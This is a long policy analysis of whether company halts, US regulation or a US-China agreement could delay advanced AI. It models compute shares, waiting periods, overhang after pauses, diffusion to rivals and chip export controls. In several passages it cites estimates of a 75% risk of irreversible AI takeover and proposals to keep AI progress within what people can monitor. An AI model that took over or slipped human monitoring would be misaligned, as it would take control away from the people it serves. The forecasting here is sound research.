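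The simplest rule is a full halt. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training and be fairly easy to check. Companies could still find more efficient ways to run existing models and could stockpile training data. The group treats a full halt as a stopgap while the government prepares something more sustainable.

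Its next option limits how companies divide their compute. In its example, at least 70% would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, so companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the 25%. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could also use. The group still assumes that the published research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them.

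*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), provides a model for estimating the delay. It covers the period between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, when AI does more and more of the research. At full speed, with half of all compute going to capability research, this period lasts 18 months. The speed of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so cutting the share from 50% to an effective 10% slows research by 55% at any given moment. Growth in total compute, which doubles every six months, makes up for some of the loss. Putting the 10% share into Gan's equations gives a period of about 28 months. If published safety research didn't help capabilities at all, the period would last about 33 months.

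A different kind of rule would restrict which models can do AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If Anthropic kept releasing models 84 days apart, its researchers would be using a model about three releases old. In the group's simulations, this rule allows faster progress than the compute shares at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. The rule would have little effect if AI contributed little to research, so people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to oppose it.

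Amodei proposes a milder version, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work, and a government agency could extend the wait. With a new model every 84 days, researchers would work one model behind most or all of the time. As with a review before release, though, the delay per model would be shorter than the wait.

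Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. He assumes for the sake of argument that there will be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability. Even if all research stopped during every wait, one wait per generation would add only twelve weeks. This is a fair criticism of the 14-day experiment, but a law along the lines Amodei suggests would add four to six times as much delay.

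Both companies also want capability thresholds. Amodei prefers them to caps on compute, and would have an agency block models that cross a threshold unless safety and security had improved to match. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The paper suggests tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and allowing developers past the first threshold only if people could still monitor what the models do.

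Neither company gives values for such thresholds, so the resulting delay could be anything from zero to permanent. OpenAI also doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A threshold based on perplexity would be hard to apply across laboratories, because they calculate it in different ways.

For the long run, the AI Futures Project prefers a system that caps risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit such as 1% a month. In the project's example, going from the Automated Coder to TED-AI at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. With the cap, the United States could reduce that risk to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

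The 1% figure is a rough approximation. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together reach 40% in 17 months, before the full-speed period ends. For the ceiling to add a year, the average risk would have to be nearer 0.6%. The larger problem is that nobody has a tested way to measure such risks. Assessors also have trouble getting full access. thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have so far given their embedded evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

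Researchers also disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. Gan finds that if a foreign rival keeps racing, the risk ceiling and the nine-month rule can raise the worldwide risk of catastrophe, because they slow the leader when models are very capable and the rival can catch up. Compute shares spread the delay more evenly. Which side is right depends largely on whether the rival slows down too.

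### Could Washington impose a halt in time?

An ordinary federal regulation takes about one to two years. An agency has to publish a draft, collect comments and answer them before it issues a final rule. A court can then suspend the rule while companies challenge it. A regulation begun in December 2026 would take effect between late 2027 and late 2028. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder is November 2027, so on his forecast the rule would probably come too late to delay that milestone. Lifland's median is January 2030, which would leave enough time.

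The government can move faster when it uses powers it already has, as it did when it restricted Claude Fable 5. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation, although the group accepts that some of its proposals may need an act of Congress. An emergency order could impose a halt within days, but it would be harder to keep in force for a year, because companies would have time to sue and a president can withdraw an order as quickly as he issues it.

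Voluntary coordination could make regulation unnecessary, but companies that agree to limit their output or research may break competition law. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

The current administration doesn't want a halt. President Trump said in September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill looks unlikely to pass while Congress struggles to agree even on reporting rules.

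The public is more sympathetic to a pause. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for such limits, and the survey question doesn't show how many people would base their vote on the issue or accept the economic cost. The result suggests that voters would probably tolerate a pause, but not that they will force governments to impose one.

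In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. An agreement with China would address only the first of these reasons, so Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

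China also limits how long the United States could stop alone. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models and methods to learn from. It therefore thinks the United States can gain at most a year or so by slowing AI development at home, unless China also chooses to slow down.

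### How long could an agreement with China last?

The most detailed plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI advance to the level of top human experts, pause there in 2035 and start again in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities. All AI research becomes public. During a long pause, both countries would accumulate chips that they could use for a sudden sprint if the agreement collapsed. To deter such a sprint, the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction".

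Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted a stricter agreement. It would ban the development of superintelligence, with no fixed end date, until it could be done safely. The researchers admit that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI, end America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race more dangerous.

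Governments are far from agreeing to either plan. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about AI. Neither measure limits training or lets inspectors into data centres. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that OpenAI's leaders have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. No government has created one.

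Gan's paper examines how long the two countries would find it worthwhile to comply if they agreed to stop improving their models. In its scenario, both continue safety research but also keep adding compute, and one country, the follower, starts six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower reaches the level at which the leader stopped.

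At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to get there. With more chips, it would need only 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two. Gan calls this shrinking response time the agreement's clock.

The countries can compensate by monitoring each other more closely, but only up to a point, because monitoring costs money. Cooperation is possible as long as

ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / η

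Here C is the value to a country of cooperating, R the value of an open race, and T the value of a secret advance that the other side fails to answer in time. The response time in months is w, and η is the cost of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, measured as the average number of discoveries inspectors would make per month if the other side were cheating. It rises as the response time shrinks. The right side is the most monitoring a country would accept before preferring the race.

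Gan sets C = 2.5, R = 1, T = 3.2 and η = 27 for both countries, which makes the left side 0.383/w and the right side 0.056. Cooperation then requires a response time of at least 6.9 months, and the actual response time falls below that after 18.9 months.

| Assumption | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|
| Base case | Month 18.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
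| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not possible at the start |

All of these dates depend on assumed inputs. C, R and T come from the values placed on survival and strategic control, and Gan says no evidence guides those values. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 75% risk of catastrophe are judgments taken from the AI Futures Project. The 31.8-month figure also falls only about four months before the end of the 36-month pause that Gan assumes.

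Other assumptions could make the agreement much shorter or longer. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. That is less than the required 6.9 months, so with the other inputs unchanged, cooperation would be impossible even at the start. In the model, a temporary lead over the frozen leader is decisive. If only reaching TED-AI first mattered, the follower would not benefit from advancing secretly. Even if the leader waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated, the leader would restart with much more compute and still get there first, in month 39.6. The pause would delay the leader by less than 22 months, because progress can be much faster after a halt.

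The model also doesn't show that countries would choose to cooperate when they could. Both sides racing remains a stable outcome throughout, because neither gains by stopping alone. The minimum monitoring in the base case catches only 32% of secret advances in time. This makes cheating a poor bet on average under Gan's payoffs, but a government that feared for its survival would probably demand much better odds of detection, and therefore more monitoring.

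The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If compute keeps growing, an agreement needs faster detection every year, and a five-year pause like Plan A's needs either very cheap monitoring or some control over the chips themselves. In Gan's model, freezing compute on both sides would end the need for ever faster detection. But both governments would have to give up data centres and chip factories they want for other reasons, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

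### Weeks, a year or several years

The evidence supports only rough estimates, and few forecasters have published a probability for a deliberate pause. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 30% chance of derailment by regulation, but that figure covers every kind of regulation, not just a pause.

There is perhaps a 90% chance of another halt of at least two weeks by at least one leading company during 2027. There were three between August and November 2026, and both companies have said they will put safety work ahead of speed when they judge it necessary. A halt of that length by all the leading American companies at once is much less likely, perhaps 15%. It would need either a government order or a joint agreement, which would face the legal difficulties that Amodei mentions.

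There is perhaps a 10% chance of a year-long halt that binds all the companies and begins before 2030. Washington would probably need a serious accident or a change of government before it was willing to act strongly, and there may be a 30% chance that it becomes willing in time. Even then, officials could choose milder measures, such as compute shares or waiting periods, that let companies keep improving their models. They might choose a year-long halt a third of the time.

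A 2–3% chance seems reasonable for a pause of several years that includes China. Such a pause could start with an American halt, but China would have to join within about a year, before it caught up, and both governments would have to accept inspections that they have not yet begun to negotiate. A slowdown without a halt is more likely than either of the longer pauses, because companies can keep earning money and governments can tighten the limits gradually.

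If the Automated Coder arrives at Kokotajlo's median date, much of the 10% chance of a year-long halt before 2030 comes too late to delay it. That halt could still delay TED-AI, and would be most likely to begin once an Automated Coder had made the danger harder to dismiss.

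## Does progress catch up once an interruption ends?

A pause delays advanced AI by less than its full length if developers recover some of the lost time afterwards. How much they recover depends on the overhang, meaning the compute, methods or data that accumulate unused during an interruption and allow faster progress later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. Progress might return to the curve it would have followed without the pause, leaving no long-run delay, or it might resume at its old rate, so that a one-year pause delays it by a year. AI Impacts thinks the actual outcome would fall somewhere between the two but does not know where.

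### What builds up during an interruption

A compute overhang consists of chips and data centres that developers could use for larger training runs but don't. An algorithmic overhang consists of methods that researchers have found, and often published, but that nobody has used at full scale. A data overhang consists of text, conversations with users and records of completed tasks that no model has been trained on. The effect on each stock depends on the kind of interruption.

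| Interruption | Unused compute | Unused methods | Unused data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Grows while companies keep buying chips | Grows, because small experiments continue | Grows while products stay on sale |
| Halt to all AI research | Grows if customers still need more chips | Hardly grows, and skills fade as staff leave | Grows while products stay on sale |
| Ban on releasing new models | Hardly grows, because training continues | Hardly grows | Grows more slowly, with fewer users |
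| Loss of chip supply | Shrinks as chips wear out | Grows, because some methods need larger runs | Grows while products stay on sale |
| Investment crash | Some chips stand idle, but few new ones arrive | Published methods remain, but teams disperse | Grows slowly |
| Ruling against training on some data | Hardly grows if companies can train on other data | Hardly grows | Legal stock shrinks, while blocked archives grow |

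A ban on large training runs can create the biggest overhang, because all three stocks may grow. Suppose available compute grows fourfold during a one-year ban. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, methods would become about 2.8 times as efficient over the year, so the first training run after the ban could use about 11 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly if a pause also reduces the number of researchers and the compute for experiments.

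Stored chips are much less useful without better methods. AI Impacts asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if it had been trained in 2018 with a run of the same size. If efficiency doubled every eight months, methods improved about 180-fold over the next five years, so the 2018 run would have achieved only as much as a 2023 run 180 times smaller.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends that regulators revise limits on training compute often, because better methods make any fixed limit less effective. It also suggests quotas on chip production, which would prevent a large stock of unused compute from building up.

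A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that if developers couldn't get more compute, they might look harder for fundamentally more efficient methods, some of which might also work at larger scale. Once the limit ended, a given amount of compute would then produce a more capable model than if there had been no limit. The post's author doubts this, since companies already have every reason to look for such methods. But the possibility is hard to dismiss, because researchers who expect no increase in compute may look in different places than they would if they expected it to double next year.

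### How much time a pause costs in Gan's model

The model that Gan uses to study agreements between countries can also estimate the delay from a pause. In it, the pace of progress equals research productivity at the current level of capability, multiplied by research compute raised to the power of one half:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^½

F is capability, which runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. K is installed compute, and x is the share of it used for capability research. φ(F) is research productivity, which rises tenfold between the two milestones because better models help more with research. At full speed, going from F = 0 to F = 1 takes 18 months.

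The delay from a 12-month pause follows in four steps.

1. Research compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every 12. At any given level of capability, the pace at month t is therefore proportional to 2^(t/12).
2. Adding up this research effort over 18 months gives a total proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83. Productivity depends only on capability, so the course needs this total whenever the work happens.
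3. A pause from month s to month s + 12 removes effort proportional to 2^((s+12)/12) − 2^(s/12), which simplifies to 2^(s/12).
4. Developers have to make up that effort at the end, so the new finishing month T satisfies 2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(s/12).

The figures below are arithmetic from the model's equations, not results that Gan reports.

| 12-month pause | Course ends | Delay |
|---|---|---|
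| Begins at the start, compute keeps doubling every 6 months | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| Begins at month 6, compute keeps doubling every 6 months | Month 25.0 | 7.0 months |
| Begins at month 15, compute keeps doubling every 6 months | Month 28.6 | 10.6 months |
| Begins at the start, compute doubles only once during the pause | Month 26.4 | 8.4 months |
| Begins at any point, compute stops growing during the pause | Month 30 | 12 months |
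| Begins at the start, compute stops growing, then doubles only every 12 months | Month 34.5 | 16.5 months |

If a developer's compute keeps growing during a year-long pause, the developer resumes with four times as much and at first works twice as fast. If the pause comes at the start of 18 months of work, the developer then completes that work in 11.2 months. If it comes at month 15, only three months of work remain, and finishing them in 1.6 months saves little time. A late pause therefore delays TED-AI more than an early one of the same length. This is one reason to slow down late, as the AI Futures Project prefers, if the aim is to gain time.

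The results depend on the assumptions about compute. If the power were one quarter instead of one half, and reaching the milestone at full speed still took 18 months, a pause at the start would delay it by 7.6 months. With a power of one, the delay would be 2.8 months. The delay also depends on how far away the milestone is. If reaching it at full speed took 36 months, the same pause would delay it by only about two months.

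Gan acknowledges that compute in the model grows whatever happens, while real limits on AI could change how much companies invest. The model also sets no minimum training time, which makes its results for long pauses hard to believe. After a three-year pause at the start, developers would complete the whole course in 3.6 months. After a five-year pause, they would need about four weeks, which is probably less than it takes to train and test a single frontier model. They would also have about a thousand times as much compute as before, and companies are unlikely to pay for that much while they aren't allowed to train better models.

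### Do pauses store up a dangerous jump?

Some critics of pauses argue that faster progress afterwards would make AI more dangerous. During the pause, safety researchers could study only the existing models. Then capability would rise several times faster than usual, leaving researchers and governments less time to deal with each new model. In Gan's model, progress restarts at twice its earlier pace after a one-year pause and at eight times that pace after a three-year pause. A government that foresaw such a jump might be afraid to end the pause.

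The jump requires chips to keep accumulating during a training ban, and Heninger doubts that they would. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, he points out that AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips. A ban would therefore reduce chip sales and probably slow the development of better chips. This argument is weaker when customers' use of existing models is growing quickly. In Gan's baseline, 45% of compute already serves customers, and companies could switch most of the rest to the same use. Companies would probably buy fewer chips during a ban, but they wouldn't stop buying.

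Developers also learn from each increase in scale. AI Impacts expects a training run of 10^28 operations to go better if the company did one of 10^27 a year earlier. It also lists ways in which AI progress leads to more progress: better models help researchers, attract staff and investors, earn revenue and generate data. A pause interrupts all of these. METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests that the help to researchers has become more important since AI Impacts wrote its list.

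An interruption may also drive away people and money. Heninger argues that even a temporary ban gives investors reason to doubt that a technology will be the next big thing. Investors could return quickly once the ban ended, but rehiring experienced staff would take longer, and students might already have chosen other careers. American nuclear builders had this staffing problem after their 35-year gap. Losing staff is a much smaller concern for a pause of a few months, since companies could keep paying their researchers.

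Governments don't have to lift a limit all at once. AI Impacts suggests a ceiling on training compute that rises gradually. Carlsmith would rather have requirements at every stage of development than a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. In Gan's model, a regulator could prevent the jump after a one-year pause by limiting capability research to 12.5% of compute instead of the usual 50%. Developers would have four times as much compute at each level of capability as they would have had without the pause, so a quarter of the usual share would reproduce the old pace. The pause would then delay progress by the full 12 months.

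If these replies are right, a sudden jump is less likely, but the delay is longer. Someone who supports a pause because progress wouldn't rebound should also expect it to postpone the benefits of AI by nearly its full length, or perhaps more.

Even a large rebound might not cancel the safety gained during the pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* treats the rebound as a side effect and argues that people should presume it matters less than the time gained, unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise. Gan's simulations, which include a rebound, give some support to this view. When a foreign rival is racing, the simulated chance of catastrophe is 80% without a pause. It falls to 29% if the leader spends a 12-month pause on safety research, but only to 71% if the leader does no dedicated safety research and uses all its compute to serve customers.

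But the model largely excludes the danger that critics fear from a sudden jump in capability. It assumes that a given increase in capability carries the same risk whether it takes a week or a year, provided safety knowledge is the same. It also assumes that the danger ends for everyone once one country reaches TED-AI. The simulations show that a pause is much more useful if safety research continues, but they therefore can't show how dangerous a jump would be.

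### Evidence from real interruptions

Heninger looked for technologies that had grown steadily, paused because of an outside interruption, and then grown rapidly back to the old trend. He examined several hundred graphs of progress, drawn from a database with 135 entries on costs and production and from 21 case studies.

The land speed record came closest to catching up after an interruption. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, almost reaching the old trend, and then stalled again. So an input can improve during an interruption and allow a jump later. But few people were trying to break the record, and people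 would probably have adopted jet engines sooner for a more valuable technology.

One partial match in several hundred graphs is weaker evidence against catching up than it sounds, because Heninger does not count how many of these technologies had an outside interruption. A technology that nobody interrupted can't show whether progress catches up. Some of the other pauses had technical causes. Progress in fibre-optic cables, for example, stalled because the next generation needed three separate improvements at once, and later returned to its trend.

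Bans that governments later lifted are more relevant, but there are few of them. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began, which doesn't suggest that producers had suddenly become much more efficient. But Heninger found no usable data on production costs, and the Great Depression also reduced what people could spend. Recombinant DNA research resumed after a seven-month pause, but under stricter rules, which limited how fast it could catch up.

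A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* suggested naval building after the treaties that limited warships between the world wars as an example. Aircraft kept improving while the limits were in force, and the United States then built dozens of aircraft carriers in a few years. Heninger found that the tonnage data were unreliable, sometimes off by a factor of ten. He also argued that the size of a navy mostly reflects the international situation. The United States built carriers quickly because it was at war, so the case is better evidence of what a crash programme can do than of how progress recovers after a pause.

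The history of AI includes at least one jump that relied on unused resources. In 2012, a neural network won an image-recognition contest using methods largely from the 1980s, along with graphics processors and a large collection of labelled photographs that had become available more recently. It got about 15% of the images wrong, while the runner-up got 26% wrong. However, no outside event had stopped researchers from combining these earlier; most had been working on other methods.

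More recent interruptions to AI are hard to interpret. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, have grown faster since 2024. This followed the pandemic-era chip shortage, but the arrival of reasoning models explains the timing better than a delayed recovery from the shortage does. The company halts of 2026 were too short to show up in Epoch AI's index, and only Anthropic can compare its planned and actual training dates.

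Because the evidence is so thin, any estimate relies mostly on reasoning about inputs. A year-long ban on large training runs that left other research alone might delay TED-AI by four to ten months. A year-long halt to all capability research would probably delay it by eight months to a little over a year. The longer delays would be more likely if the halt began late or if companies stopped adding chips.

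## Do brakes in one place delay the world or only change who leads?

People who oppose slowing AI in one country or company often argue that a rival will take the leader's place. People who favour it reply that followers learn from the leader, so halting the leader slows them too. If a developer with a seven-month lead stops for good, advanced AI could arrive about seven months late, assuming its followers do all their own research, or never arrive, assuming they can only copy.

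### How followers learn from leaders

Methods and capabilities spread, or diffuse, from leading developers to others mainly through publication, distillation, hiring and theft.

Once a method is published, developers in every country can read it at the same time. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the training method for its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, so leading developers can also learn from those behind them. American companies now keep more of their methods secret, but rivals can still see from each new product what is possible.

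In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. This spares it some of the expensive work of producing good training examples. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. A follower can only distil a model it can query, and copying answers rarely makes its own model much better than the original.

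New staff bring knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which experiments failed. People move easily between American companies. Meta, for example, recruited a group of OpenAI researchers in 2025. Visas and security rules make moves between the United States and China harder.

Theft can give a follower a finished model or the code behind it. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying files about the company's AI chips and software while he secretly worked with Chinese companies. A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but doesn't learn from it how to build the next one.

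If a leader stops training, followers can still learn from its existing papers and models for a while. If it keeps training but stops releasing models, rivals can't distill the new ones but could still steal them. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to protect their models against a hostile government. It argues that racing could therefore give China superhuman AI soon after the United States develops it, while slowing down and improving security could lengthen the American lead. Slowing down works only if security improves faster than the lead shrinks.

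### How long would a follower need?

Gan models a follower that keeps working at full speed whatever the leader does:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month through diffusion. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and fades as the follower draws level. A follower that relies on it will therefore take longer to catch a halted leader than the leader's original lead. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

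catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is how much progress the follower gets from diffusion for each unit it makes itself. With a six-month lead, the follower catches up in six months if u is close to zero and in 12 months if u is 3.9.

In the full model, research also speeds up as compute and capability grow. A follower six months behind then gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up after a halt. The 81% is the amount of diffusion that makes the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time consistent, and nobody has measured it. With the same 12-month catch-up time, the simpler equation gives 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

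The calibration also makes the follower very weak on its own. At the same date and level of capability, its research would run at 13% of the leader's pace. Pace in this model rises with the square root of research compute, so the leader could match the follower with less than 2% of its own research compute. Chinese developers probably have more than 2% of the leader's compute. UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China* reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Some of that revenue may come from other customers, but the forecast still suggests a lot of Chinese demand.

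Gan also models followers that depend less on the leader. In the table below, the leader halts permanently when it reaches the Automated Coder. Without the halt, it would reach TED-AI in month 18. The last column is calculated from Gan's equations and is not a result in the paper.

| Follower's initial progress from diffusion | Its own research pace, compared with the leader's | Time to catch the halted leader | Follower reaches TED-AI |
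|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months | Month 48 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months | Month 37 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months | Month 31 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months | Month 24 |
| None | 100% (equal compute) | 4.4 months | Month 20 |

A follower with equal compute catches up in less than six months because it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage. In that case, the leader's permanent halt delays TED-AI by less than two months, compared with 30 months in the first row. In every row, the follower's compute is assumed to keep doubling every six months, which China might not manage without foreign chips.

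If the leader instead stops for only the first 12 months, while its compute keeps growing, it reaches TED-AI in month 23.2, before the follower in every row except the last. So a one-year American halt would delay the world by about as much as a worldwide one, unless China could do research almost as fast as the United States.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead with little capability research. In Gan's main calibration, it needs to devote only about 0.86% of its compute to this research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it devotes only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. If the follower's research is stronger than Gan assumes, the leader needs to devote a larger share to stay ahead.

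### What rivals did during the 2026 pauses

The company halts of 2026 are a small test of whether rivals take a leader's place when it slows down. When OpenAI announced its August pause, it said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Meta had released Muse Glimmer, a model that anyone can download, eight days earlier. But Meta also held back a model that year over safety and security concerns, so the headline overstates the difference between the two companies.

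Google kept going when two of its competitors held back. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, and Anthropic was delaying its next training run in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents.

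These releases show that a pause at one company does not stop the public frontier from advancing, but not that Google sped up in response. Developing a frontier model takes months, so Google had probably begun work on these models before its rivals stopped. Evidence of a response would have to come from changes in Google's compute, hiring or training plans, which outsiders can't see.

A pause at one AI company can delay the world only by about as much as that company leads its closest rival. If a company is two months ahead and pauses for six weeks, it still reaches advanced AI first, up to six weeks late. If it is only two weeks ahead, a rival gets there first, and the world's delay is two weeks. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a permanent halt at one of them would probably delay the first arrival by a few months at most. Its rivals would lose a source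 of ideas but could hire its researchers and win its customers.

### Export controls as a natural experiment

American limits on chip sales to China are the main real-world test of this question. They restrain China, which is behind, rather than the United States, which leads, so they can't show how China would cope with an American halt. But they can help show how much Chinese developers need advanced chips.

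| Date | American rule | How Chinese developers still got chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on selling China chips above set performance limits | Earlier stockpiles, slower chips made for China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, also covering sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad | Rental abroad, smuggling, the still slower H20 |
| 2025 | Wider "AI Diffusion" rule announced in January and dropped in May; H20 sales blocked in April and allowed again in July | Rental abroad, smuggling, H20 purchases |
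| January 2026 | Licences for the faster H200 | Some H200 purchases, rental abroad |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips used abroad to serve Chinese companies | Too early to tell |

Before the November rule, Chinese companies could rent chips in foreign data centres, have chips diverted through other countries, or design their own and have them made abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls tightened. BIS, the American export-control agency, had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already restricted some of this business.

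Smuggling is hard to distinguish from renting chips abroad. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models, suggesting that developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Such patterns can show which type of chip a developer used but not where, so the chips could have been smuggled into China or rented in Malaysia.

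The export limits on individual chips were severe. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that the move to permit exports of faster chips could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. They also find that Nvidia's data-centre chips double in speed every 1.43 years in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for AI. At that rate, the gap could shrink from about six and a half years of chip progress to about two and a half. Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average, so Chinese developers must have found ways to compensate. They can use more chips, rent better ones or borrow methods.

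Beijing is responsible for part of the current shortage. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. But about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). A researcher quoted by UA.News says China had largely refused H200s because it preferred to develop its own chip industry. The head of BIS told Congress in 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese output has probably grown since, but China would give up less by refusing 600,000 foreign chips if it had plenty of its own.

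Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped the licensed shipments. The new rental rule took effect two days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sellers now need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre gives Chinese companies the computing power of more than about 758 H100 or H200 chips. That is far less than a frontier training cluster, which has tens of thousands of chips.

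The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026), so any effect on new models would appear in 2027 at the earliest. The text of the rule does not cover chips inside the United States, so Chinese companies may still be able to rent those.

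Chinese companies say that chips matter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. Martin Lau, president of the technology company Tencent, told investors in May 2025 that it had a strong stockpile of chips. After the November 2026 rule, he said it "sets everyone back in China". Companies have reasons both to complain about controls and to reassure investors, but Lau's later remark is more credible because it was bad news for Tencent's shareholders.

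### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of the gap fall between four months and a year.

| Source | Estimate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023, range 4 to 14 | Chinese and American models on its capability index |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | 4 to 8 months | Open and closed models |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months | Chinese and American capability |
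| Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Chinese models and American companies |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates the gap between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones. Most leading open models are Chinese, but some are not, and some Chinese developers keep their best models closed. The estimate therefore does not directly measure China's lag.

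Estimates of the American lead also depend on whether they include unreleased models. In October 2026, Anthropic had three finished models that it hadn't released. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after training, comparing only public models understates the American lead. The choice of tests matters too, because distillation and practice on familiar benchmark questions can raise a model's scores more than its ability to do long, unfamiliar tasks.

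The random error in a single model's score on Epoch AI's index can also be almost as large as the gap, so one comparison between two models is weak evidence of whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

Even a perfectly measured gap wouldn't show which of the two claims is right. A follower that copied everything after seven months would stay seven months behind, and so would an independent follower that started seven months later and grew equally fast. They would behave differently only if the leader stopped for more than seven months, because the copier would then have nothing left to copy, while the independent follower could keep advancing.

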